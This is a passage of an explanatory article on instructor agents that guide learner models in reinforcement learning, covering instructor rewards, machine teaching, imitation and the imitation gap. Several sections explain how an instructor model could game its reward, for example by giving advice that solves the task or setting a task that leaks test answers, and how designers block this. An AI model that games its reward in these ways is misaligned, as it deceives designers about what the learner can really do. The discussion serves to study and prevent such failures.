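# Instructor agents that guide a learner policy during training

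## What an instructor agent is

An instructor agent is a program whose actions change how another program, the learner, learns a task. It may demonstrate the task, suggest a move, briefly take control, grade an attempt, explain a mistake or pick the next exercise. The learner is tested afterwards without the instructor's help. Most papers call the two programs teacher and student, though some call them proposer and solver.

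*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea of teaching a machine to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that one might teach it as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing had a human teacher in mind. Using a program as the teacher became attractive because learning by trial and error takes a great deal of experience, which is slow to collect and tends to cause damage when the learner is a robot.

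### One training loop

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to do chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household. This model, the learner, tries each chore several times, a program checks whether the chore got done, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in the successful attempts more likely. After every ten training steps, the instructor, GPT-5.5, examines the record. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model, and its own parameters never change. It can make up to fifteen requests for evidence: success rates by type of chore, single attempts, all the attempts at one chore side by side, or its own last three decisions. It then writes short pieces of advice, which the training program adds to some of the learner's prompts for the next ten steps.

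At step 40 of one run, the statistics showed three types of chore where the learner was weak, and GPT-5.5 read four failed attempts at each in full. In chores with two objects, the learner kept picking up the first object again after placing it, or never looked for the second, so GPT-5.5 added a strategy for finding and placing the second. In chores that involve examining an object under a lamp, the learner found the object or the lamp but did not bring them together, so GPT-5.5 added advice that gave the order of actions. The learner already had advice on heating but still reheated objects it had put down, so GPT-5.5 rewrote that advice to tell it to place the object once and stop. GPT-5.5 left the cleaning advice unchanged but had the program show it less often, because the learner was already doing well at cleaning.

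New advice is first tested on a set of reserved chores. The current learner attempts them with no advice, with the old advice and with the proposed advice, and GPT-5.5 receives the three success rates before choosing what to keep. Training then resumes, the learner's behaviour changes, and its new attempts become the evidence for the next round.

A few lines of good advice in a prompt can change what the learner learns by making it succeed more often at hard chores. The algorithm compares attempts at the same chore with one another, so the learner gets no update if all of them fail or all succeed. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both outcomes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. With eight attempts, that is about 8% at p = 0.01 and over 99% at p = 0.5.

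The learner succeeded on 93.9% of chores when tested without any advice, compared with 86.7% for the same model trained by the same algorithm with no instructor. The algorithm's developers published the second figure, which averages over the chores differently (a plain mean of its six chore types gives about 84.6%, which would make the gap wider). In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues took the learner at several points between steps 20 and 80 and trained three copies for twenty more steps, one with the revised advice, one with the old advice and one with none. The copy trained with the revised advice did best every time.

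An instructor can also make training worse. When GPT-5.5's proposals were used unchecked, success fell to 79.8%, well below training with no instructor. A fixed set of tips, written for another project and never revised, gave 78.6%. Showing the advice in every prompt gave 86.0%, apparently because the learner never practised without it. These results come from one learner on one benchmark, but they suggest that more guidance doesn't always produce more learning.

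### The basic vocabulary

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A reward is a number that scores what happened, such as 1 for a finished chore and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. Reinforcement learning is any method that adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise its expected return.

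Imitation needs no reward. The learner adjusts its policy to match records of what an expert did in various situations. In distillation, a closely related method, the learner matches another model's outputs or the full set of probabilities behind them. The probabilities carry more information than the outputs alone because they show how likely the instructor is to choose each alternative, as well as its first choice (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*).

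The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a learner's action probabilities are from an instructor's. For an instructor's distribution q and a learner's distribution p, it is the sum, over all actions a, of q(a) log[q(a)/p(a)]. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the instructor gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10% and the learner gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural-log units. Swapping q and p gives about 0.51, so the direction matters. The first direction, forward KL, mostly penalises a learner for giving too little probability to actions the instructor rates as likely, while reverse KL mostly penalises it for giving too much to actions the instructor rates as unlikely.

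Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without achieving what the measure was for. The household loop is open to it because GPT-5.5 receives the learner's success rate with the advice in view, and the surest way to raise that rate would be to give advice that solves the whole task. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by telling GPT-5.5 to leave the learner meaningful work and by withholding the advice from at least half of the practice, on average.

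### A definition, and the methods it leaves out

The most careful definition of instruction comes from Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020), in *Agents Teaching Agents*, a survey of work on game-playing agents and robots. Instruction, for them, is information that a teacher communicates to a learner in order to speed up its learning, on four conditions:

- it is specific to the task at hand;
- the learner can interpret it and take it in;
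- it arrives during training;
- the teacher devises it without detailed knowledge of the learner's internal representations and parameters.

Demonstrations, suggested actions and numerical feedback all meet the conditions. A reward function that an engineer writes before training fails the third condition, and copying one robot's model into another fails the fourth. Silva and colleagues also assume that the learner uses reinforcement learning and that the teacher is competent at the learner's task, though it need not always be better than the learner. The learner can ask for help, or the teacher can watch and step in. The household loop meets all the conditions and both assumptions, and GPT-5.5 steps in without being asked.

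The fourth condition made sense for the cases the survey addressed, such as robots from different manufacturers that have to help each other without access to each other's software. In language-model training, by contrast, one laboratory usually has full access to both models. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes a text and the instructor scores it token by token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common variant that compares the two models only on the tokens to which the learner assigns the highest probability. On a natural reading, the definition excludes this method, because the training signal cannot be computed without the learner's internal probabilities. One could argue, however, that output probabilities are not quite "representations and parameters", and that the instructor's half of the comparison does not depend on them.

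The assumption that the instructor can do the learner's task has held up less well. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write practice problems for a copy of itself, to help the copy make progress on mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. The practice problems helped even though the instructor could not do the learner's task.

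If instruction is defined as intended to speed up learning, an agent that passes on a harmful habit, by design or by accident, is not an instructor. But Silva and colleagues worry about hacked and malicious teachers a few pages after giving that definition, which suggests that they did not mean it strictly. It seems better to count as an instructor any policy whose actions change another agent's training. That definition leaves some cases unclear, such as an opponent in a game, which also changes a learner's training.

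### The channels of influence

An instructor can teach a learner in several ways, and the names for them overlap. Najar and Chetouani found that researchers used "advice" for rules, hints, critiques and even demonstrations, and "feedback" for both grades and corrections. They propose two useful distinctions. A demonstration requires the teacher to carry out the task, while advice does not, and guidance concerns future actions, while feedback concerns past ones.

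| Channel | What the instructor sends | What changes in the learner | Usual names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Records of itself doing the task | The recorded actions become more probable in the recorded situations | Imitation learning, learning from demonstration, supervised fine-tuning |
| Advice and takeover | A suggested action for the present situation, or an action carried out in the learner's place | The experience it collects, and through that its policy | Action advising, guidance, intervention |
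| Scores | A number for an attempt, an action or a single token | The scored behaviour becomes more or less probable | Evaluative feedback, critique, on-policy distillation |
| Explanation | A hint, strategy or correction in words | What it tries with the words in view; training then reinforces what worked | Scaffolding, hints, language feedback |
| Task choice | The next task, or a rule for drawing tasks | Which situations it practises, and so where it improves | Curriculum learning |

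A single method can combine these channels. In *SWE-growth* (2026), which trains agents for software engineering, the learner first imitates the instructor's recorded actions. It then retries the selected tasks and switches to reinforcement learning on those where it succeeds only some of the time and still does worse than the instructor.

Takeover gives the clearest evidence that a learner need not become a copy of its instructor. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) describes a driving agent whose instructor intervenes during training. The instructor had learned under other conditions, but it was useful early on because it crashed far less than the untrained learner. By the end of training, the learner earned more reward, drove faster and had lower safety costs than the instructor.

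*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) is an example of explanation. It sets up a conversation in which a fixed instructor with private knowledge comments on the learner's attempts at mathematics and coding problems. Training then uses the learner's own turns from the conversations that ended in a correct solution. Explanation can overlap with demonstration, since part of a worked solution is both a hint and a partial demonstration. For example, when Zhang and colleagues applied their method to mathematics, GPT-5.5 also adjusted how much of each reference solution the learner saw, on average between about a quarter and a third.

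### Three meanings of "teacher"

Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026) note that *TransCurriculum*, their paper on training a four-legged robot to run, uses the word "teacher" in two senses. The two teachers share no parameters. The first selects tasks. It divides the possible combinations of commanded speed, terrain, friction and load into 4,000 bins and chooses which bins the robot should practise. The second is a policy that moves the legs. It has privileged information, the friction of the ground and the mass of the body, which the simulator provides but a real robot lacks. A student policy therefore learns to mimic this second teacher while estimating the missing quantities from its own recent history.

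Distillation adds a third sense of "instructor", a model that the student imitates. The student also imitates a privileged policy, but the two teachers have different advantages. A larger model is better at the task, while a privileged policy may be no more capable than its student and only have access to more information. Song and Zheng describe the extreme case, in which a language model that is given the solution supervises the same model without it.

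The sense a paper intends matters because each of the three kinds of instructor fails differently. A poor selector has the learner practice the wrong tasks. A poor model passes its errors on to the learner that copies it. A privileged policy can always act correctly and still be a bad example, because its actions may depend on facts the learner cannot observe. GPT-5.5 in the household loop fits none of the three very well, because it does not choose the chores and the learner does not copy it.

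### Teacher-student methods and curricula

Instructor agents are only one kind of teacher in teacher-student methods. In many of these methods, the teacher only supplies answers once the student's training begins. *RAIL* (2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which the teacher first learns to maximise its own return. Its policy then stays fixed while the student learns to approximate it from whatever the student can observe. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) follows the same order with language models, pairing smaller teachers (1.5 and 3 billion parameters) with larger students (7 and 14 billion).

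Some cases fall in between. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) trains the teacher to continue a student's half-finished reasoning to a correct answer, then freezes the teacher. The teacher has therefore adapted to the kind of unfinished reasoning a student produces, but it doesn't adapt as the student improves.

Whether a teacher counts as an instructor is better judged by how much its actions respond to the learner, which is a matter of degree, than by whether its parameters are frozen. GPT-5.5 was frozen, but its actions at step 40 depended on what the learner had done in earlier steps, unlike the contents of a fixed file of demonstrations.

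A curriculum is the selection and order of the tasks on which a learner trains. It is one channel of instruction, but it need not involve an agent. For example, a schedule that puts easy examples in the first half of training and all examples in the second is a curriculum, even though nobody monitors the learner while it runs. Other kinds of help need not involve an agent either. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "assisted reinforcement learning" for any outside information, whether it comes before, during or after training, and whether it comes from a person, a repository or another agent. In one of its examples, the designers of a simulated bicycle added a small reward for riding towards the goal. This is assistance without an instructor agent, because the designers fixed the rule before training began.

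### What the instructor is trying to raise

Unlike a fixed schedule, an instructor that learns or follows written instructions tries to increase some quantity, which varies considerably between systems. The classical teacher in *RAIL* maximised its own return, with no student involved. The task selector of Mishra and colleagues learns to predict the robot's results, then favours bins where it predicts high reward, along with their neighbours. In the household loop, GPT-5.5 has no reward and works from a page of principles and some success rates. Sundaram and colleagues reward their instructor for the learner's measured improvement, but they measure it only on a sample of problems after ten short updates.

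Designers want a learner that does the task well by itself. Each of these quantities is a proxy for that goal, and each could rise without the learner getting better at doing the task alone. Assessing any instructor therefore means asking which quantity it tries to increase and whether that is what the learner needs.

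## What the instructor is rewarded for

A learner in a maze has an ordinary decision problem, in which it observes its position, chooses a move and collects a reward at the exit. Its instructor has a second decision problem, in which its actions change the learner. *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022) sets out the instructor's problem in general form. The state is the learner, or strictly the current values of all its parameters. An action is a piece of instruction, such as a new starting point in the maze or a different step size for the learner's updates. A transition is a training update, and the reward depends on the learner's performance.

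The instructor learns on a longer timescale than the learner. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained programs to advise a learner at Pac-Man, and noted that one teaching session can span many of the learner's games. The instructor's return therefore covers a different period from the learner's, and its reward can differ too, for example by favouring fast progress over a high score. The learner also keeps changing its policy, so advice that helped in its tenth game may not help in its five-hundredth. Because one episode for the instructor can be a learner's whole training run, an instructor that needs a thousand episodes may require training a thousand learners.

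### The two-level objective

Write φ for the instructor's parameters, θ for the learner's and J for the learner's score on a test. The instructor supplies some material, the learner makes an update Δθ(φ) by training on it, and the instructor's problem is to

maximise J(θ + Δθ(φ)) over φ.

The upper level is the choice of φ, and the lower level is the learner's ordinary training. Ideally, the learner trains to convergence on the material before taking the test. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single update instead. In this system, one copy of a language model writes questions and answers from textbook passages, and a second copy trains on them. Retraining the second copy to convergence after every change in the first would take far too much compute. It would also hide that a learner needs different questions at different stages.

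The instructor and the learner have separate rewards. In *INFUSER*, the learner is rewarded for matching the instructor's reference answers, some of which may be wrong. Only the instructor's reward depends on questions with verified answers.

If the instructor knows both the target and the learning rule, it can sometimes solve the problem exactly. Researchers call this case machine teaching. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 that separates two classes of numbers. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 random labelled examples to place the threshold within 0.001. If it can choose which numbers to ask about, it needs about ten, because it can halve the remaining interval each time. An instructor who knows the threshold needs two examples at any level of precision, one just below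 it and one just above, because any learner that fits both must put its threshold between them. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) uses the same construction.

The examples an instructor should choose depend on the learning rule as well as the target. Suppose the instructor wants to teach the line y = 2x with the single example x = 1, y = 2. A learner that uses ordinary least squares finds a slope of 2. A learner that uses ridge regression, which penalises large slopes, finds a slope of 1 if the penalty weight is 1. An instructor who knows about the penalty can supply the false example x = 1, y = 4, and the learner then finds a slope of 2. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same mathematics describes an attacker who poisons training data.

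Almost no instructor of a large neural network has this knowledge. Nobody can write down the parameters of a language model that does household chores well, and no simple formula predicts how a given lesson will change the model. Zhu and colleagues call the opposite extreme a black-box student, where the instructor supplies data and sees only the resulting score.

### Why not differentiate?

The direct way to improve φ is to calculate how J changes with it. By the chain rule, that is the effect of the learner's new parameters on its score, multiplied by the effect of φ on those parameters. The second factor is hard to compute because the update already contains a gradient. Differentiating it again introduces second derivatives, and the computer has to store the update's intermediate results to work backwards through them. *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026) identifies both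 problems. Lewandowski and colleagues add that the optimisation tends to become harder as the chain of updates gets longer. Some steps also have no useful derivative. A written question is a string of discrete tokens, a pass/fail mark jumps from 0 to 1, and a learner may practise in a game whose rules aren't available in differentiable form.

Reinforcement learning avoids the second factor because it doesn't require knowing how the update works. The instructor samples an action, the learner trains, and the test returns a number R. The training algorithm then changes φ in the direction that makes the sampled action more probable, by an amount proportional to R. Averaged over many samples, these changes follow the gradient of expected reward, even though the algorithm differentiates only the instructor's policy.

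The disadvantage is that each trial yields only one number, whereas a derivative would give a direction for every parameter. Each trial also requires a learner update. Sundaram and colleagues ran these updates but kept them few and short. Chen and colleagues judged it impractical for their system to rerun the update for every proposed question, so they looked for an approximation.

Their approximation relies on a single fine-tuning update being very small. The gain in test score is then roughly the inner product of the direction that would raise the score and the direction in which the update moves the learner. Chen and colleagues estimate the first direction from the learner's attempts at 800 verified science questions, and the second for each generated question. The instructor's reward is the cosine of the angle between them. Training on a question should help if the cosine is near 1, do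 little if it is near 0, and do harm if it is negative. Because the reward reflects the effect of only one update, a question that prepares the learner for something later may get no reward.

Exact differentiation is still feasible in narrower settings. In *MetaOPD* (2026), a small network sets each token's weight in on-policy distillation. For every batch, the program makes a virtual update of the learner, measures the learner's loss on reference solutions, differentiates back through the virtual update to adjust the network, and then makes the real update. This is feasible because the token weights and the loss vary continuously and the gradient passes through only one update. *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* combines the two approaches by differentiating with respect to the weight on each practice example and using the result as a reward for the model that wrote the example.

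### Two general systems

In *Learning to Teach* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2018), the instructor selects which examples to keep from each batch of training data as it arrives and discards the rest. Its input is a short list of features rather than the learner's parameters. Some features describe the example, such as its label or the length of a sentence. Others describe the learner, such as its average training loss so far, or the two together, such as the learner's loss on that example.

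The instructor receives a single reward at the end of the learner's training run. The reward is −log(t/T), where t is the batch at which the learner first passes a chosen accuracy on held-out examples and T is the maximum number of batches. Passing halfway through earns about 0.69, and passing a tenth of the way through earns about 2.30. The reward depends only on how quickly the learner passes the threshold, so nothing that happens afterward affects it.

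Fan and colleagues trained the instructor on half of each training set, froze it, and used it to teach a new learner on the other half. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the new learner reached 96% accuracy with about 45% of the examples that a learner without an instructor needed. The share of examples needed was about 50% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 75% for IMDB film reviews. These counts leave out the discarded examples, which the instructor still had to process, but in a separate test on CIFAR-10, training with the instructor also took less clock time. The choice of examples mattered, because discarding the same proportion at random did not work as well.

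The instructor's learned behaviour also differed by task. With images, it increasingly discarded easy examples and kept hard ones, while with film reviews it moved from easy to hard. A fixed easy-first rule would have suited only the film reviews. In another film-review experiment, Fan and colleagues changed the reward from speed to accuracy after fifteen passes through the data. The learner's final accuracy was 89.46%, compared with 88.54% without an instructor and 88.80% with a standard easy-first method.

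Lewandowski and colleagues wanted an instructor that could control any part of training without features designed for the job. Raw parameters described the learner poorly, even when it had only 19,000 of them, because two networks can behave alike and have very different parameters. They therefore described the learner by its behaviour. Their program records what the learner does with each input in a sample, and another network compresses these pairs into a short vector.

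In one study, the instructor receives −1 for every step until the learner reaches a target score, plus the change in the learner's score at each step. It was tested on choosing starting positions in Four Rooms, a small grid world, and goals in Fetch Reach, a simulated robot arm task. The table gives the area under the learning curve, averaged over ten runs, so a higher number means faster or better learning.

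| What the instructor sees | Instructor's reward | Four Rooms | Fetch Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's behaviour | Speed plus progress | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| Learner's raw parameters | Speed plus progress | 2.1 | 13.9 |
| Features after Fan and colleagues | Speed plus progress | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Learner's behaviour | Speed only | 20.3 | 16.5 |
| Learner's behaviour | Reward after Fan and colleagues | 23.6 | 14.2 |

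On the robot arm, removing the progress term reduced the total by more than half. The behavioural description easily outperformed raw parameters, but its advantage over hand-picked features was small and, on the robot arm, not statistically significant. The instructor's training also limits what it can teach. In another experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues trained an instructor on synthetic problems to adjust a learner's step size. The instructor did better than the best constant step size on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, but worse on CIFAR-10.

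### The candidate rewards

Designers have tried many rewards for instructors, most of which are versions of five basic ones. In the table, p is the learner's success rate on a task.

| Instructor's reward | How to calculate it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Own task performance | The instructor's own return on the task | Whoever does the task well also teaches it well |
| Difficulty | 1 − p | The learner fails because it has something left to learn |
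| Learnability | p(1 − p) | Mixed results come from partial mastery |
| Learning progress | The learner's score after an update minus its score before, often on the task it is practising | Gains from one update to the next add up to the ability that the designer wants |
| Learner improvement | The learner's score on a fixed test after instruction minus its score before | The test represents the goal, and the instructor can raise the score only by teaching |

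Fachantidis and colleagues tested the first assumption. They trained six instructors to play Pac-Man and had each advise new learners with 1,000 suggestions, one every four moves. The two most helpful instructors ranked fourth and last as players. The last-ranked instructor averaged 2,493 points a game, compared with 3,634 for the best player, but it improved every type of learner it advised. One of the better players made one type of learner significantly worse.

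Their explanation is that a skilled player values a move on the assumption that skilled moves will follow it, but a learner takes the suggested move and then goes back to playing its own way. Consistent players seemed to make better instructors than high-scoring but erratic ones. Playing skill may still matter. Among thirty instructors trained the same way, skill correlated weakly and positively with teaching results, though the correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

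Difficulty and learnability take little computation to measure, because the training program already records how often the learner succeeds. Learnability also has a mathematical justification, since p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass/fail result and algorithms like the one in the household loop need mixed results. A high score therefore means that the task will produce a large training signal, but not necessarily a useful one. Chen and colleagues list ways a question can look hard without being instructive: its wording may be ambiguous, it may not match its source document, or the instructor's reference answer may be wrong.

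*INFUSER* compares its system with SPICE, a similar one whose instructor earns most when the learner solves a question about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter learner trained with *INFUSER* averaged 40.6% on four tests of general reasoning, compared with about 38.8% in SPICE's published results. With a 4-billion-parameter learner, the averages were 35.4% for *INFUSER* and 35.0% for SPICE. This is only weak evidence that *INFUSER*'s more elaborate reward improves results, because SPICE's scores come from its developers' own tests and the systems differ in more than the instructor's reward.

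Of the five rewards, learner improvement is the closest to what designers want, and it can train an instructor effectively. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a tutoring model for a smaller model's accuracy after a conversation minus its accuracy before. The smaller model's parameters never changed, so "learning" here means better performance with the conversation in context. The smaller model solved 36% of problems unaided, 48.6% after conversations with the untrained tutor and 69.0% after conversations with the trained one.

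The same reward was much less effective when the tutor had trained with only one kind of learner. Xu and colleagues simulated learners that respond only to particular styles of teaching. A tutor that trained only with undemanding learners brought the average to 52.0%. The choice of learners that generate the reward can therefore matter at least as much as the reward formula.

### Five invented tasks

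A small example with invented numbers shows how the rewards diverge. An instructor can set one of four tasks:

- Task A is one that the learner has already mastered. It succeeds 95% of the time and gains nothing from more practice.
- Task B is to guess a coin flip. The learner succeeds half the time and can never do better.
- Task C is hard but instructive. The learner succeeds 20% of the time, and practice raises its score on other problems by 0.06.
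- Task D is impossible.

An instructor rewarded for difficulty sets task D, which is the hardest because it has no solution. One rewarded for learnability sets B, and only one rewarded for the learner's improvement sets C. Rewarding the instructor for its own task performance doesn't guide its choice, since its skill is the same whichever task it sets.

Another task, E, happens to reveal the answers to the test that determines the instructor's reward. The designers also keep a held-out test that does not affect this reward.

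| Task | p | Difficulty | Learnability | Gain on the instructor's test | Gain on the held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mastered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 |
| B: coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C: instructive | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| D: impossible | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: reveals answers | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0 |

The instructor that set C now sets E, which earns it five times as much reward. This can happen without intent, because if the instructor sets E once by chance, the large reward makes it more likely to set E again. Difficulty and learnability are worse proxies, but they are safer here because both rank E low.

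The held-out test lets the designers discover the problem, but it doesn't change the instructor's behaviour, because the instructor isn't rewarded for it. If they add it to the reward, it becomes one more score for the instructor to raise, and they need a new held-out test. The remaining option is to stop answers from leaking. Chen and colleagues never show their instructor the 800 verified questions, and Xu and colleagues block any message that contains the final answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) argues that, in tutoring generally, whether a reward for learning gains favours teaching over giving away answers depends on how the designers measure learning.

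### Delay, noise and forgetting

Even with a sound test, training has to identify which of the instructor's actions helped. In Fan and colleagues' system, one number at the end of a run is the reward for every decision to keep or discard an example. Good and bad decisions in the same run therefore get equal credit, and only the average over many runs separates them. Lewandowski and colleagues' progress term gives the instructor a signal after each action. Because their instructor maximises the sum of its rewards, it can still learn to set a task that helps only several steps later. Xu and colleagues give no credit for messages that never reached the learner, and compare each remaining message with those at the same point in other conversations about the same problem.

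Noise is a separate difficulty. If a learner's accuracy is near 50% on a 100-question test, each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 7 points. Task C's gain of 6 points would be hard to distinguish from noise in a single trial. The test would need about 1,250 questions to reduce the standard error of the difference to 2 points. Xu and colleagues reduce this kind of noise by testing the learner repeatedly on the same problem.

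Repeated testing doesn't remove the differences between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained their system three times at each of two sizes. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the standard deviation between runs was over 2 points at both sizes, which is larger than many effects researchers want to detect.

The training algorithm can also add noise. To compare questions in a group, a common method divides the differences in their rewards by the group's standard deviation. If the questions are almost equally useful, this makes trivial differences look important. Chen and colleagues add the average spread across all groups to the divisor. When a group's spread is 0.01 and the average is 0.10, the spread after scaling is about 0.09, compared with 1 under the common method.

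An instructor rewarded for the learner's progress could earn more by letting the learner forget something and then teaching it again. Whether this works depends on how the designers count losses. Suppose the learner's score falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and then recovers. If the reward is the change in score, as in Lewandowski and colleagues' progress term, the instructor loses 0.3 and then regains it, for a total of zero. Without discounting, the rewards over a whole run add up to the final score minus the first. If the designers counted only rises, the instructor would earn 0.3 each time the learner forgot and recovered.

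A reward that ignores the size of changes has the same weakness. For tasks whose scores have no fixed scale, Lewandowski and colleagues suggest +1 for any rise and −1 for any fall. On its own, this reward would give the instructor −1 for a single fall of 0.3 and +3 for a recovery in three steps of 0.1, a net gain of 2. But they combine it with the −1 for each step before the target, so each rise totals 0, each fall totals −2, and the instructor loses reward over the cycle.

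The reward could also fail to penalize forgetting that happens between measurements, for example while the learner trains on something else. These problems are possibilities inferred from how the rewards are calculated, not experimental findings. They cannot arise in Xu and colleagues' system, where every conversation starts from the same frozen learner. The instructor cannot change the score before tutoring, so it can increase the improvement only by raising the final score.

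## Demonstrations and the gap between what instructor and learner can see

An instructor that gives demonstrations has usually trained to raise its own return, which was a poor guide to teaching ability in the Pac-Man experiments. With demonstrations, it is a poor guide because the learner gets into bad situations that the instructor never encounters, and because the learner may lack information that the instructor relies on.

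### Cloning and compounding errors

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. The instructor performs the task many times while a program records each situation and the action that followed. The learner trains on these pairs as labelled examples and then acts alone. ALVINN, a small neural network from the late 1980s, learned this way to steer a van using 30-by-32-pixel camera images.

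Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010) argue in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that cloning breaks this assumption because the learner's own actions affect what it sees next. A learner that drifts towards the edge of the road sees views that no demonstration contains, since the instructor never drifted. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the demonstrations.

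Suppose a task lasts T steps, a bad step adds a penalty of at most 1, and the learner errs at a rate of ε in the situations the instructor visited. Ross and Bagnell showed that the bound on the learner's extra penalty grows with the square of T. In the simplified form taught at the University of Washington, the learner's total penalty exceeds the instructor's by at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 100, the same as the penalty for getting every step wrong, so the bound guarantees nothing.

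The square arises because the learner has about a Tε chance of making a mistake during an episode, and the first mistake can spoil up to T steps. If a single mistake ruins the rest of a 100-step episode, a learner with a 1% chance of error at each step spoils about 37 steps on average, compared with one if it could recover immediately.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, trains the learner on the situations it gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

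1. Train the learner on the instructor's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the instructor what it would do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the existing data, retrain the learner on everything, and return to step 2.

If the learner now errs at a rate of ε in situations it reaches itself, it makes about Tε mistakes in an episode. The extra cost is also about Tε, or 1 in the example, provided the instructor's answers show how to recover from a mistake at a cost of about one step. On a cliff road, where one mistake is fatal, DAgger's advantage disappears. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods on two imitation problems and a sequence-labelling benchmark. Both bounds describe worst cases, and theorists are still studying how much the length of a task matters, for example in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*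 (2024).

DAgger needs an instructor that can say what to do in any situation, which is hard for a person but easy for a program. The learner must also be able to follow these instructions using only what it can observe.

### The two doors

Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Only the instructor can see where it is, but the learner can take a penalty of 1 to read a sign that shows the right door.

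The instructor knows which door is correct, so it opens that door immediately and earns 10 every time. The learner can't see which door is correct, so all of the demonstrations look the same to it at the start, but half continue with "left" and half with "right". Cloning therefore teaches it to open each door half the time, which earns 5 on average. The learner would earn 9 by reading the sign first, but the instructor never demonstrates this because it doesn't need the sign and reading it lowers the reward by 1.

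Neither more demonstrations nor DAgger would help. When DAgger queries the instructor in front of the doors, the instructor names a door. The learner could easily copy that action if it had read the sign, but the instructor's answers don't teach it to go to the sign.

The instructor already earns the maximum return of 10. Training it further on its own return would only make it more likely to ignore the sign. An instructor that read the sign even though it didn't need to would earn only 9, but a learner that copied it would also earn 9.

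The example is a version of Tiger Door, a puzzle from 1995, with payoffs ten times those in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025). That paper also describes a variant with no sign, where the prize is worth 2 behind the left door and 1 behind the right. A cloned learner again picks a door at random, which earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door earns 1. Imitation can therefore fall short even when there is no information to gather, because the demonstrations show which door was right each time but not how much the prize was worth.

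Researchers call this shortfall the imitation gap. It can also affect a language model that learns from a copy of itself that can see the solution.

### Following the instructor only when it helps

One remedy leaves the instructor unchanged and also gives the learner the task's reward. The learner then maximises the expected discounted sum of

r_t − wH_t,

where r_t is the reward at step t, H_t is a cross-entropy that grows as the learner's choices depart from the instructor's, and w is the weight on imitation. If w is too high, the learner guesses at the doors, and if it is too low, the learner gets little benefit from the instructor. Designers often searched for a good weight separately for each task.

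Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, adjust the weight during training. They train a second learner on reward alone and compare its return with that of the main learner. The weight is

w = α/(1 + λ),

where α is the largest weight allowed and λ is never negative. After each comparison, the program subtracts from λ a multiple of the main learner's return minus the reward-only learner's return. When imitation is helping, λ falls and the weight rises. When the reward-only learner is ahead, the weight falls, reaching a quarter of its maximum at λ = 3. (The published pseudocode has the opposite sign in this update, but the derivation and the accompanying explanation agree on the version given here.)

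Shenfeld and colleagues tested TGRL on a simulated robot hand turning a pen to a target orientation. The instructor knows the pen's position and velocity. The learner has only touch sensors and joint readings, so it must feel along the pen to work out how the pen is positioned, which the instructor never needs to do. The learner succeeded 47% of the time when trained with reward alone, 54% with imitation alone and 73% with TGRL, close to the instructor's 78%.

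A learner can also surpass a poor instructor in this way. With an instructor that succeeded 40% of the time, TGRL learners reached a 100% success rate in a maze version of Tiger Door. They reached 65% in a harder maze with lava, where training on reward alone produced no successes.

Detecting where imitation fails is not enough, because the learner's mistake may come before that point. An earlier method, ADVISOR, relies more on reward in situations where the learner cannot predict the instructor's action. In the Tiger Door maze, this happens at the fork between the two possible goals, but the learner should already have gone to a button elsewhere in the maze that reveals the correct goal.

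TGRL depends on the reward-only learner making reasonable progress, because otherwise the comparison sets too low a standard. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce this problem by letting both learners train on each other's experience. A more basic limitation is that the instructor never changes. When Li and colleagues tested TGRL on a simulated four-legged robot with incomplete observations, it performed about as well as its underlying algorithm without an instructor, so the safeguard worked but the learner gained almost nothing from instruction.

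### Penalising what the learner cannot copy

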